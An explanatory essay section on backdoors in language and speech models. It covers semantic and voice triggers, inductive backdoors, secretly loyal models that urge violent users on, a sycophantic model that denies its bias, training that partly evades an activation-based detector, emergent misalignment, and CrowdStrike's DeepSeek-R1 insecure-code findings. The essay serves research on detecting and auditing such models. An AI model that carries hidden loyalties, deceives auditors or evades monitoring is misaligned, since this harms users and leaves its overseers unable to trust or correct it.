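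In general, this method takes far too long to run, but Christiano and colleagues prove that it becomes efficient whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. They also give a quicker defence for small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A branch with 20 questions applies to only about one random input in a million, so the defender can simply count the questions and treat an input that leads down a very long branch as suspicious.

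Counting questions examines how a function reached its answer, which an auditor would like to do with a language model. Christiano and colleagues say that examples of such defences are scarce. Nobody has proved that language models belong to an efficiently learnable class, and the theorem requires learning to work for every distribution of inputs. Real attackers also choose their own triggers rather than using random ones. Christiano and colleagues note that the restriction to random triggers doesn't fit their main interest either, which is AI systems that might learn by themselves to cooperate only when they seem to be in training.

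### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare methods that remove a backdoor without looking for it to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. One of their examples is a tax office that buys a fraud-detection model whose maker has a secret list of people the model always clears. The office can confirm that the model is accurate on average, but not that it is accurate for everyone.

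The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Say a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo some large number, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and calculates

$$x + y = (x + u) + (y - u),$$

using the program for each of the three operations. All three are right about $0.85^3 \approx 61\%$ of the time. After 101 repetitions with new values of $u$, the majority answer is wrong in at most about 1% of cases. The user never learns which inputs were bad.

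An attacker would gain nothing by corrupting only the answer to 2 + 2, because the program would almost never have to add 2 and 2. But a cleverer attacker could corrupt every sum that begins with 2, so Goldwasser and colleagues need a version in which each query, taken on its own, is an ordinary random input.

One defense works for problems where the right answer is close to a linear function of the input, meaning that it changes at a nearly steady rate along any straight line. The defender picks two suitably random points on a line through an input $x^*$, runs the suspect model on them, and extrapolates from the two answers to $x^*$. The defender repeats this and takes the median result. The model never has to process $x^*$ itself, where the attacker may have planted a wrong answer. This method needs no training data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes roughly as many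 examples as there are numbers in each input. But the basic method can magnify the model's ordinary errors by a factor close to that number.

Goldwasser and colleagues have related methods for polynomials and for yes-or-no functions that consist of a few strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees. The methods require the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can measure. They also require the true answers to follow one of these kinds of function and the inputs to be evenly spread. They assume nothing about how the attacker hid the backdoor, so they work even on undetectable backdoors.

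This is better protection than the 2022 paper's suggestion of averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input. Averaging works only when the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. If the attacker has corrupted the answers for all the inputs close to the original, the average will be corrupted too.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that cleaning a suspect model takes no less work than training a new one if the right answer for one input gives no information about the right answer for any other. Language has plenty of structure, but nobody knows how to use it to work out the right answer to one question from a model's answers to random others. For example, the museum cannot answer "When do you open on Sunday?" by sending its chatbot two random questions and extending a line through the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary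 and leave open whether common kinds of real-world data would allow a similar method.

### Whether code is any better off

Detection has hard limits in ordinary software too. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Switching to French on some input is a property that only some programs have. If a checker could always decide whether a program has it, someone could take any program $P$ and write a new program that runs $P$ and then, if $P$ finishes, switches to French. The checker's result for the new program would show whether $P$ finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every $P$, so the checker can't exist.

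The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still be right about most programs and sometimes answer "don't know". Engineers can also write programs to be easier to check. For example, the operating-system kernel seL4 has a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires.

Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to a language model that reads and writes a limited amount of text. Such a model has a finite number of possible inputs, so a program could in principle test them all, though there are far too many to do so in practice. The practical limits come from how long a test would take, and they apply to code as well.

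Christiano and colleagues prove one such limit for circuits, which are programs reduced to simple logical steps. Their proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which disguises circuits so that if two behave the same, no efficient test can tell their disguised versions apart. If an attacker uses it, no efficient defender in their game can do much better than guess at random, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

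The proof assumes that one-way functions and this kind of obfuscation exist, and it involves no training or learned weights. Cryptographers have constructed such obfuscation from well-studied assumptions, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical. Christiano and colleagues also note that a defender who had the original key used to build the circuit could easily recognise the trigger.

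Locked triggers are far more practical. A program can store a cryptographic hash of its trigger, a short value that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and compare it with the hash of each input. An engineer who reads the code can see that it checks for a trigger, but can't work out what the trigger is if it is too hard to guess. If the trigger also decrypts the code that runs next, the engineer can't see what the program will do either.

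Gauss, spyware that the security company Kaspersky discovered in 2012, had an encrypted section that would open only on a computer with a particular configuration. Kaspersky's analysts could not decrypt it and asked the public for help. Requiring a digital signature on the trigger gives the attacker even more control, because someone who records one valid trigger still can't make another for a different command. The XZ attack used a private key for this purpose.

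Some backdoors in software are hard to confirm even when everything is public. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues cite Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator in an American government standard. In 2007, two researchers pointed out that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. Nobody could tell from the published algorithm and constants whether anyone had kept such a number.

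### Which limits come from learning

A model is a program, with its weights as data. A detector that worked on all programs would also work on all models, so a proof that some models can hide a backdoor is also a proof about programs. Proofs about hiding backdoors in programs can also carry over to models, because a neural network can carry out any logical circuit. Obfuscation and cryptographic locks therefore limit what anyone can find out about computation in general, and they do little to show that attacks in weights differ in kind from attacks in code.

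Learned weights differ from source code because they are unreadable even when they hide no attack. Legitimate source code is usually readable, so an engineer who finds a disguised section in a loan program has good reason to reject it without knowing what it does. Kaspersky's analysts did not have to decrypt Gauss to know that nobody should run it. But a bank can't reject a neural network for being unreadable without rejecting them all. Dual EC DRBG caused so much trouble for the same reason, since even a version without a backdoor would have contained random-looking constants.

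Software engineers can often change what normal code looks like by requiring it to be simple, or by taking its constants from a public source such as the digits of π, which leaves little room to choose them for a secret purpose. Model developers could similarly take the random numbers used in training from a public source, but they can't set the weights this way because training determines them.

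An attacker who poisons training data also has to teach the model the trigger rule by example, and Kaneko's theorem implies that a defender with enough of the right examples can learn the rule too. Ordinary malicious code doesn't have this restriction, because a programmer can write in any trigger condition. The restriction should matter most for attackers who can only publish poisoned text and have no access to the training run or the finished weights, but it won't help a defender who hasn't found any triggers.

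## Triggers that respond to meaning or to circumstances

A program can wait for any condition its programmer can state exactly, such as a message containing "blue umbrella". It is hard to state exactly when a museum visitor is thinking of complaining to a newspaper, but a guide would recognise such a visitor after a few sentences, and a language model might too. Researchers call a trigger semantic when it depends on what an input means, such as its topic, rather than on an exact string. Other triggers depend on circumstances, such as who is using the model or what it is connected to.

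### From a phrase to a person

The simplest learned triggers work almost like a text search. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that gave the verdict "benign" when its input cited one particular section of one internet standard. The researchers expected it to have learned a general rule, such as "any technical authority followed by a section number", because a rule should be easier to store in a small adapter than an exact sequence of eight tokens. They tested 42 phrases, including citations of other standards and sections, and found that the model had learned something narrower. Backdoors often respond to fragments of their trigger, but they don't necessarily respond to similar text.

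A writing style can also be a trigger, as in the published attacks that Kaneko tested. Two messages with no words in common could therefore set off the same backdoor.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Robin Haselhorst, Lucie Flek and Florian Mai, describes a test model whose trigger combines tone with topic. The model quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user writes obsessively about the series, but answers a neutral question about the books normally. Another model's answers lean towards redistributing wealth only when the user both claims to work for the US federal government and asks about policy.

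The trigger may be something unstated about the user. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses several test models from the UK AI Security Institute. One gives uncritical praise when the user seems to be a researcher at Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else, and it denies doing so when asked.

In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) made a person's voice the trigger. Their tampered speech-recognition models transcribe most people normally but write a fixed phrase when they hear the target, the actor Judi Dench in the main tests. On recordings of Dench that the models had never processed, the backdoor worked 90.2% of the time for OpenAI's Whisper-medium and 97.0% for Nvidia's Parakeet. Other speakers set it off in at most 1.7% of clips. The victim activates the backdoor by talking, so the attacker doesn't need to add anything to the victim's input. People who check only transcripts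 cannot see the trigger, because a transcript doesn't record whose voice it came from.

The voice trigger was less reliable for four other actors, with average success rates on Whisper-medium of 50% to 68%. Telephone-quality audio lowered the rate for Dench to 53%. When Naomi Watts was the target, the speakers who sounded most like her also triggered the backdoor in 10.9% of clips. Further training on clean speech reduced the success rate on Whisper-medium to at most 2.3%, but in a model that combines speech and language, training on one clean dataset only reduced the average rate from 46.5% to 32.5%.

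### What a program would need

Ordinary software could imitate most of these triggers, but only if the programmer added something.

| Trigger | What a programmer would have to add |
|---|---|
| A fixed phrase | One line that compares text |
| A writing style | Code that analyses grammar or word choice |
| A topic | A list of keywords, or a trained text classifier |
| A particular speaker | A voice-recognition model and a profile of the target's voice |
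| An opportunity to help somebody | A system that can understand a situation and plan |

Keyword searches are a poor way to detect a topic. A search for "Harry Potter" would miss a message about Hogwarts and would catch a complaint about the price of the box set. A trained classifier does better but is harder to hide. If the attacker ships one with a compression library, a reviewer will wonder why the library contains a text classifier. If the program sends text to an outside AI service instead, the reviewer can find the request in the code, and a network administrator can see the outgoing traffic.

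A language model doesn't need such an addition, because it already distinguishes topics, tones and kinds of people in its normal work. A model may also make distinctions that its task doesn't require. A transcription model should produce the same words whoever speaks them, yet Krčo and colleagues could use a simple classifier to identify the target's voice from a speech model's internal activity with about 98% accuracy. They conclude that ordinary training for transcription doesn't remove information about the speaker. The attacker only has to link a new response to a concept the model already has.

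This also means an auditor who finds the part of a model that recognises Harry Potter fans has no evidence of an attack, because every large language model can recognise them.

Some software, such as a spam filter or a voice assistant, already contains a legitimate classifier. Malicious code in such a program could use the classifier's output as its trigger, so the attacker would have to add as little to recognize the trigger as with a language model. But the attacker would still have to write the branch that acts on the output, and a reviewer could read that branch.

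### Triggers that are missing from the training data

Suppose somebody fine-tunes the museum's chatbot on questions about painters. The answers about Monet, Degas and Renoir are in French, and those about Turner and Constable are in English. If a visitor then asks about Cézanne, whom the new data never mentions, the chatbot may well answer in French, because its earlier training linked Cézanne with France. Searching the new data for "Cézanne" would not have revealed this behavior.

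Betley and colleagues described backdoors of this kind in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes an inductive backdoor as one that emerges when a model generalises from training examples that are each harmless. Neither the trigger nor the behaviour need appear in those examples. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on innocuous biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, such as the name of his dog, without naming him. The model generalised from these details to Hitler's identity, and answered as him when a request asked for a certain format and as a normal assistant otherwise. The training data included the format, but an inspector searching it for Nazi material would have found only innocuous facts about a person.

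*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes models trained to insert vulnerabilities into code when they infer that they are working alongside other AI agents. To test how far the trigger generalised, the researchers kept five kinds of clue out of training, including chatter between agents in log files. A model trained on a wide range of other clues still wrote vulnerable code in 97.6% of tests on the missing ones, according to one automated check, and in 66% according to another. A model trained on a narrow range did so in 18.5%. The first model also had more training data, so variety may not explain the whole difference. Unlike the trivia about Hitler, this data contained the bad behaviour itself, which a filter could look for.

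In *Lilith* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor with a single trigger, but it also responded to a family of related triggers that were not in the training data. A defender who blocks only the trigger from a known incident could therefore leave the others working.

Most data filters evaluate one example at a time. They can remove an example that contains malicious code or encourages violence, and a search can remove every example with a known trigger phrase. Neither method helps when no single example is bad, because the filter would have to predict what a model will learn from the whole collection.

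People are not good at predicting what a dataset will teach a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) generated 6,575 datasets meant to look like ordinary training data while teaching a model something unexpected, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers asked to predict the effects of 64 datasets, some more surprising than others, were right in 63% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, though larger models did not reliably predict better.

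The 86% result is encouraging but probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. The test asked a question that random guessing would answer correctly half the time. A company screening its data has to think of the possible effects itself, and most of its datasets will be harmless. The test datasets were also meant to change a model's behaviour generally. If the change appeared only under some condition, the company would have to predict that condition as well.

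### Finding a topic trigger

Microsoft's scanner needs leaked training data, and a topic trigger may leak very little. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 outputs, and only one was related to a trigger topic. It came from their Harry Potter model and was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*. That question would not have activated the backdoor, because it isn't obsessive.

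Activation-matched finetuning, the paper's own method, ranked this output second of the 512. The first and third were strings of numbers, apparently noise. An auditor who read the top few would have seen the question, but it would have looked like an ordinary one about a children's book.

The method starts with a public model that the auditor trusts. The auditor trains it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost never contain the trigger, the copy learns how the suspect normally works and gets no practice in the hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures how much they differ on each prompt $x$:

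$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert.$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the list of numbers that layer $l$ produces at the end of the prompt. A high score means the suspect model is doing something the copy didn't learn. The auditor doesn't have to see any bad output, or even have the suspect model generate an answer.

Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, at 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional series was 2.7 above. Neither group contained the real trigger, but together they come close to describing it. For the model whose trigger required both a federal job and a policy question, groups related to each half ranked in the top 5%.

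A semantic trigger can be easier to find than an arbitrary string, because an auditor who happens to test a related topic gets a signal. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find a meaningless string that the model has memorised, which has no related inputs of this kind.

They also tried training the Harry Potter model to evade the method. In one run, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 31st, but the backdoor then worked on only 48% of triggers, down from all of them. In the run with the most pressure to hide, the group fell to 86th and the backdoor worked on 13%. They take this as evidence that an attacker can't hide from the method without damaging the backdoor. That seems right, but an attacker might be content with a backdoor that works half the time, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss one ranked 31st.

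The method needs the suspect model's weights and a clean model to compare them with, preferably from the same family, because the rankings were much less accurate with a model from another family. The tests covered models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a few of the prompt groups were deliberately close to the triggers. Some prompt group will rank first even if the model has no backdoor, so a person still has to decide whether a high score for Harry Potter, for example, is a sign of one.

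### Secret loyalty

At the far end of the range, the attacker doesn't choose a trigger. In a position paper for ICML 2026, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without the operators, auditors or users being told. This actor, which they call the principal, could be a foreign government or an executive at the company that makes the model.

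Suppose the museum's chatbot is secretly loyal to a rival museum. It might mention the rival's new exhibition to a bored visitor, give a wealthy donor a discouraging answer, or tell a conference planner that the lecture hall holds fewer people than it does. The attacker specified only which museum to help, and the model worked out these actions itself.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes the two scales Kwon and colleagues use to classify such models. One is how widely the loyalty activates, from a single password to continuous judgement about every conversation. The other is how freely the model acts, from one fixed action to whatever it thinks will serve the principal. An ordinary backdoor is narrow on both. A password could also activate a loyalty that lets the model act very freely, but a defender could still look for the password.

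People who treat secret loyalty as a separate problem argue that tools for reconstructing triggers will not work when there is no trigger to reconstruct, because the model acts when it judges that it has an opportunity, and this may never take the same form twice. They also see an advantage for defenders, who can list the actors that somebody might plausibly want a model to serve. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number at about 25 high-priority principals, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to a leading developer's training systems. That is far fewer than the $10^{15}$ possible triggers of three tokens, but each principal takes longer to check because a tester has to see how the model treats it in many situations and compare this with how the model treats others.

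### Auditing a narrow loyalty

Lamerton and Roger built the first test models with narrow secret loyalties, using the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5. The models are secretly loyal to a politician, called A. When a user shows extreme views that would benefit A if acted on, the models encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise, they behave like normal assistants.

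In new test conversations that met the condition, all three models showed the behaviour about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% when the user did not hold such views, and at most 1% when another politician stood to benefit.

The audits used five black-box methods. The auditor could question the model directly, write the beginning of an answer for it to finish, have it continue plain text without chat formatting, or let it write the user's messages as well as its own. The fifth method was Petri, an AI agent that invents scenarios and holds conversations with the model. Lamerton and Roger repeated the audits at five levels of knowledge.

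| Level | What the auditor knows | First four methods | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | Found nothing | No reliable difference from untampered models |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | Found nothing | No reliable difference |
| 3 | Level 2, plus what activates this loyalty | Found nothing | No reliable difference |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | Revealed the loyalty in 0% to 17% of responses | Little or no difference |
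| 5 | All of the above | Could confirm the loyalty but had nothing left to discover | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations |

Each figure for the first four methods comes from only 30 responses, so the 17% is five responses. The zeros are more convincing together, because they cover 1,350 responses across the three models and the first three levels, with no detections.

The Level 3 result is the most discouraging. These auditors knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty, but they found nothing because they didn't know which politician the model favored. Knowing the politician's name helped more than knowing the activation condition.

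Even at level 5, loyal-looking behaviour does not prove that a model has a loyalty. The untampered model with 1.5 billion parameters gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with Petri, presumably because a small model will comply with almost any suggestion. Lamerton and Roger therefore compared how often responses were loyal to different politicians. With the simpler methods and full information, 18% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses were loyal to politician A, and between 4% and 8% were loyal to each of four others.

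An auditor without inside information could make this comparison for every plausible principal and condition. With 25 principals, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, that comes to

$$25 \times 100 \times 20 = 50{,}000$$

conversations. A list of 2,000 principals would take four million. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical. A large developer could probably afford 50,000 automated conversations, but the right condition has to be among the 100, and the conversations have to bring out the behaviour. They often might not. In three further models, for which the poisoned examples made up between about 3% and 12.5% of the training data, the loyalty appeared in 56% to 65% of test conversations. Petri, knowing both the principal and the condition, brought it out in 3 of 60. A search would have cleared two of those three models.

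Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rate each one from 1 to 5 for how worrying it was. In the dataset with 12.5% poison, five of the seven conversations with the top score were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3% it was one of three, though even one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

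These numbers are very small, and in each sample the monitor also gave two harmless conversations the top score. At that rate, about 2%, a developer with ten million conversations would get about 200,000 false alarms. The poison was also conspicuous because it showed an assistant urging people towards violence. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers might be able to pass on a loyalty through data that looks innocent. They did not test methods that examine the weights, but suggest that those may do better.

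### Whether anyone can instil a broad loyalty

These models do one kind of thing in one kind of situation. People who write about secret loyalty worry most about models that would look for opportunities everywhere and choose their own actions. Whether anyone can train such a model is an open question.

The amount of training required is one reason for doubt. Lamerton and Roger also gave the 7-billion-parameter model an ordinary backdoor, with a fixed phrase as the trigger and a fixed sentence as the response. It worked every time after training on fewer than 900 examples. The narrow loyalty took a dataset of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. A broad loyalty might need even more data, which would give anyone monitoring the data more to find.

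The model may also learn the wrong loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a hypothetical attacker who wants a model to favour Kim Jong Un on a few subjects but gets one that favours authoritarian governments in general, which people would notice. The article says there is little evidence that this will be a serious obstacle, and that the narrow loyalty models behaved as intended. The three main models did, but Lamerton and Roger also trained a comparison model on a simpler dataset, and it acted for the wrong politician in 19 of 100 tests, mostly for politicians similar to A. They think the true figure is closer to 13 because their automated judge over-reported loyalty.

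An attacker would have trouble checking the result, too. A fixed trigger can be tested by typing it in, but an attacker who wants a model to serve a government for years, in unforeseen situations, has to run much the same tests as an auditor, and those tests often miss behaviour they are meant to find. Unless the attacker instils the loyalty at the end of training, it also has to survive the training that follows.

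The best reply is that a large model already contains a great deal of information about any important government or company, including its goals and how a covert supporter would behave. Training would then only have to link this information to a new disposition. The Hitler experiment makes this argument more plausible, because the model produced a whole character from a few details. But answering questions in character is a smaller task than pursuing someone's interests across thousands of unrelated jobs while judging when it is safe to act. The published experiments show that narrow loyalties are practical, at least in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but have not shown the same for broad loyalties, which remain a possibility.

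### Malware that waits for its target

Whether hidden behaviour appears can also depend on how the model is deployed. Quantising a model changes its weights slightly, and a behaviour could in principle appear only afterwards. Fine-tuning can be the trigger, according to work by Gloaguen and colleagues that Krčo and colleagues cite, so a customer might activate a backdoor just by adapting the model to a new job. Processors differ slightly in how they round arithmetic, which might give an attacker a delicate way to single out particular hardware. Access to tools is a simpler trigger, because an agent's input usually includes a description of its tools, and a model can respond to that as it responds to any other text. In all these cases, a test result applies only to the copy and set-up tested.

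Malware has long been able to activate only in particular circumstances. Part of the spyware Gauss was encrypted, and Gauss derived the decryption key from details of the computer it was running on. Kaspersky's analysts could see how it tested each computer, but not which computer would produce the right key.

Gauss's trigger was better hidden than any of the semantic triggers described here. A computer that almost matched the target did not set it off, whereas a voice similar to the target's sometimes activates a speech backdoor, and prompts about related topics can reveal a topic trigger. Code is also better at checking physical circumstances, because a program can read a computer's settings directly, while a language model on its own has only the text it is given.

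But whoever wrote Gauss had to know the target computer's configuration in advance. An attacker who plants a semantic trigger can target anyone who sounds like a government lawyer without knowing their name, address or computer. The locked section of Gauss was also noticeable, whereas a model with a semantic trigger has no such section.

Malicious code could therefore already wait for a target and hide the target's identity from people who had the whole program. The ability to define the target by meaning, without adding visible components, is new in practice for most software. Models can also respond to triggers that appear nowhere in their training data, which is a larger change because even a complete record of what went into the model might not reveal them. A model with a broad secret loyalty, if anyone manages to build one, would have no close counterpart in malicious code, and its nearest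 precedent is an employee who secretly works for somebody else.

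## Telling a planted behaviour from an accident

The XZ backdoor was clearly deliberate, because programmers don't accidentally hide working code in compressed files and add a script to the release archives to unpack it. Odd conditional behaviour in a model is more ambiguous, because ordinary training produces it too. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues) studies backdoors that nobody planted. An attacker whose backdoor was discovered could claim that it was one of these.

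### The DeepSeek-R1 study

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports that R1 writes less secure code when its instructions mention subjects the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly rather than through DeepSeek's app, so no outside filter could have changed the answers.

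The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and told the model each time that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. To this they added phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They used 121 wordings in all and sent every combination five times, which gives

$$50 \times 121 \times 5 = 30{,}250$$

prompts per model. The added phrases had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should have made no difference to the code.

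Another language model graded each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). CrowdStrike compared this model's grades with a person's for 85 programs and found that the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Its errors would create a difference between wordings only if it made more of them when a program mentioned something like Tibet.

With no added phrase, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, gives 16% for a Western open-weight model in the same test, so R1 was not unusually careless. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure for R1 rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, and in its introduction writes "up to 50%". These are relative figures:

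$$\frac{27.2 - 19}{19} \approx 0.43.$$

The share of vulnerable programs rose by 8.2 percentage points. Each wording got 250 responses, so if R1 refused none of the requests, the number of vulnerable programs rose from 47 or 48 to 68.

CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several phrases, including mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Uren suspects the company picked its most striking results, because it gives an exact rate only for the Tibetan example. The largest of more than a hundred differences is probably partly due to chance.

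In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group. The site worked, but R1 had left out the code that checks who is logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's panel. They repeated the request, and every site had severe flaws. When they asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

R1 also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong. In some cases, its written reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line refusal. These refusals are easier to explain than the weak code, because Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and bans content that could undermine national unity.

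CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to know why the code got worse, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. It favours emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow unintentionally produces broad bad behaviour. Political training may have taught R1 to associate certain names with bad things, and that association may have affected its programming.

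TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reports that the company had considered other explanations for earlier results, including deliberate sabotage and R1 having learned from worse code from some parts of the world. The Decoder, citing the *Washington Post*, gives those results as insecure or faulty code in about 23% of ordinary responses and over 42% of responses for projects linked to the terrorist group Islamic State. Most developers train their models not to help Islamic State, so the higher rate fits a general link between disapproval and bad code at least as well as it fits a Chinese plan.

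Others saw more intent in the study's findings than its authors did. The Republican congressman Darin LaHood said the study showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security, though Uren thinks this comment is not entirely justified on technical grounds. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, connects the findings with "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Even Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of counter-adversary operations, told Cyber Daily that users of such a model were unknowingly using a "Loyal Language Model".

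CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks, and its article ends with an offer of a free trial, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. That makes its doubts about sabotage more credible, because an accusation would have attracted more attention. DeepSeek had not responded to the earlier results when Tom's Hardware published *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

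### Attempts to repeat the result

A small team failed to reproduce the effect. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes testing two of CrowdStrike's phrases and a control on 20 tasks, with five attempts at each. The team saw no noticeable difference. It also found none when it asked the judge yes-or-no questions about particular flaws, or when it graded 282 samples with conventional scanning tools.

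This is weaker evidence against CrowdStrike than it sounds. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, an experiment with 100 programs per phrase would find a statistically significant difference only about 28% of the time. The team's first judge also rated about 85% of R1's programs vulnerable with no phrase added, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz adds that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the team had no background in security.

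Mentioning an industry in the prompt doesn't seem to be enough on its own to make code less secure. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) ran 5,355 tests on seven models, with prompts about eight industries, including energy and nuclear power. Scanning tools flagged 11.4% of the programs written for these prompts and 14.0% of those written for neutral prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. But the study didn't test political phrases, and R1 wrote code for only 43% of the prompts.

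Two later studies found similar effects in other Chinese models. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* compares four Chinese models with one American one. When the instructions mentioned a US government customer, one of the Chinese models produced 130% more vulnerabilities, and two of the others also got worse. Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, nevertheless states that the models "did not generate backdoors". It could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs because models refused the rest, and the comparison may be uneven if a model refuses some tasks more often than others.

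One of Booz Allen's examples shows how a model could produce bad code without sabotage. When asked for missile-telemetry software, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax quoted in its reasoning a rule against helping with military systems. It wrote the software anyway, with more bugs than usual, including references to six software libraries that don't exist. The rule covered military work in general and didn't single out any country.

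*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes tests by Luria's company, Hirundo, on Qwen3-Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model was 19% more likely to write a hackable app for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one, and asking for secure code didn't help. After Hirundo removed the model's political alignment, the gap disappeared, and the model built working apps as often as before on ten other tasks.

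If this holds up, poor training examples from certain regions are a less likely explanation, at least for Qwen3-Coder. But the gap could disappear in the same way whether Alibaba intended to give Americans weaker code or caused the gap by accident through political training. Hirundo publishes the modified model, so it has an interest in the result. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team as of 1 November 2026.

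### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is named after *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The original model rarely did so, but the fine-tuned one did more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. In some answers it gave harmful or violent advice, and in others it said that AI should enslave humanity.

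This effect depended on the apparent purpose of the training examples as well as their content. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it didn't appear when the examples presented the insecure code as educational, or when the code was secure. The effect also occurred in a Qwen model. How it spreads from one task to another remains unclear, according to Nature Asia.

Developers can therefore end up with harmful behaviour that they neither wanted nor put in the training data, and anyone who alleges sabotage has to rule this out. But R1 is only loosely similar to the model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code, which gave bad answers to general questions. CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek trained a model on political answers and got insecure code, and only when certain names came up. A direct test, roughly the reverse of Hirundo's experiment, would give a clean model the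 political training with no code in it and then measure the security of its programs.

### What the evidence says about intent

Bayes' theorem shows how far evidence $E$ should change someone's mind about whether a behaviour was planted:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{planted} \mid E)}{\Pr(\text{accident} \mid E)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{planted})}{\Pr(\text{accident})} \times \frac{\Pr(E \mid \text{planted})}{\Pr(E \mid \text{accident})}.$$

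The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence would be under each explanation. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer sabotaged a model, then finds that the model writes weaker code in response to sensitive names. If the probability of this behaviour is 90% when the developer planted it and 60% when it is a side effect of political training, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the probability of sabotage rises from 5% to about 7%.

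All the numbers here are illustrative, including those in the table, which adds a different kind of evidence and a more suspicious investigator.

| Evidence | Probability if planted | Probability if accidental | Suspicion that began at 5% | Suspicion that began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat weaker code when sensitive names appear | 0.9 | 0.6 | 7% | 60% |
| Code that sends passwords to one particular server when those names appear | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

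The first kind of evidence leaves people close to their original views, which may be partly why LaHood and CrowdStrike drew such different conclusions from the same experiment. More testing of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, because even if a million prompts established beyond doubt that R1 writes weaker code for Tibetans, that finding would still be only about 1.5 times as likely under one explanation as under the other.

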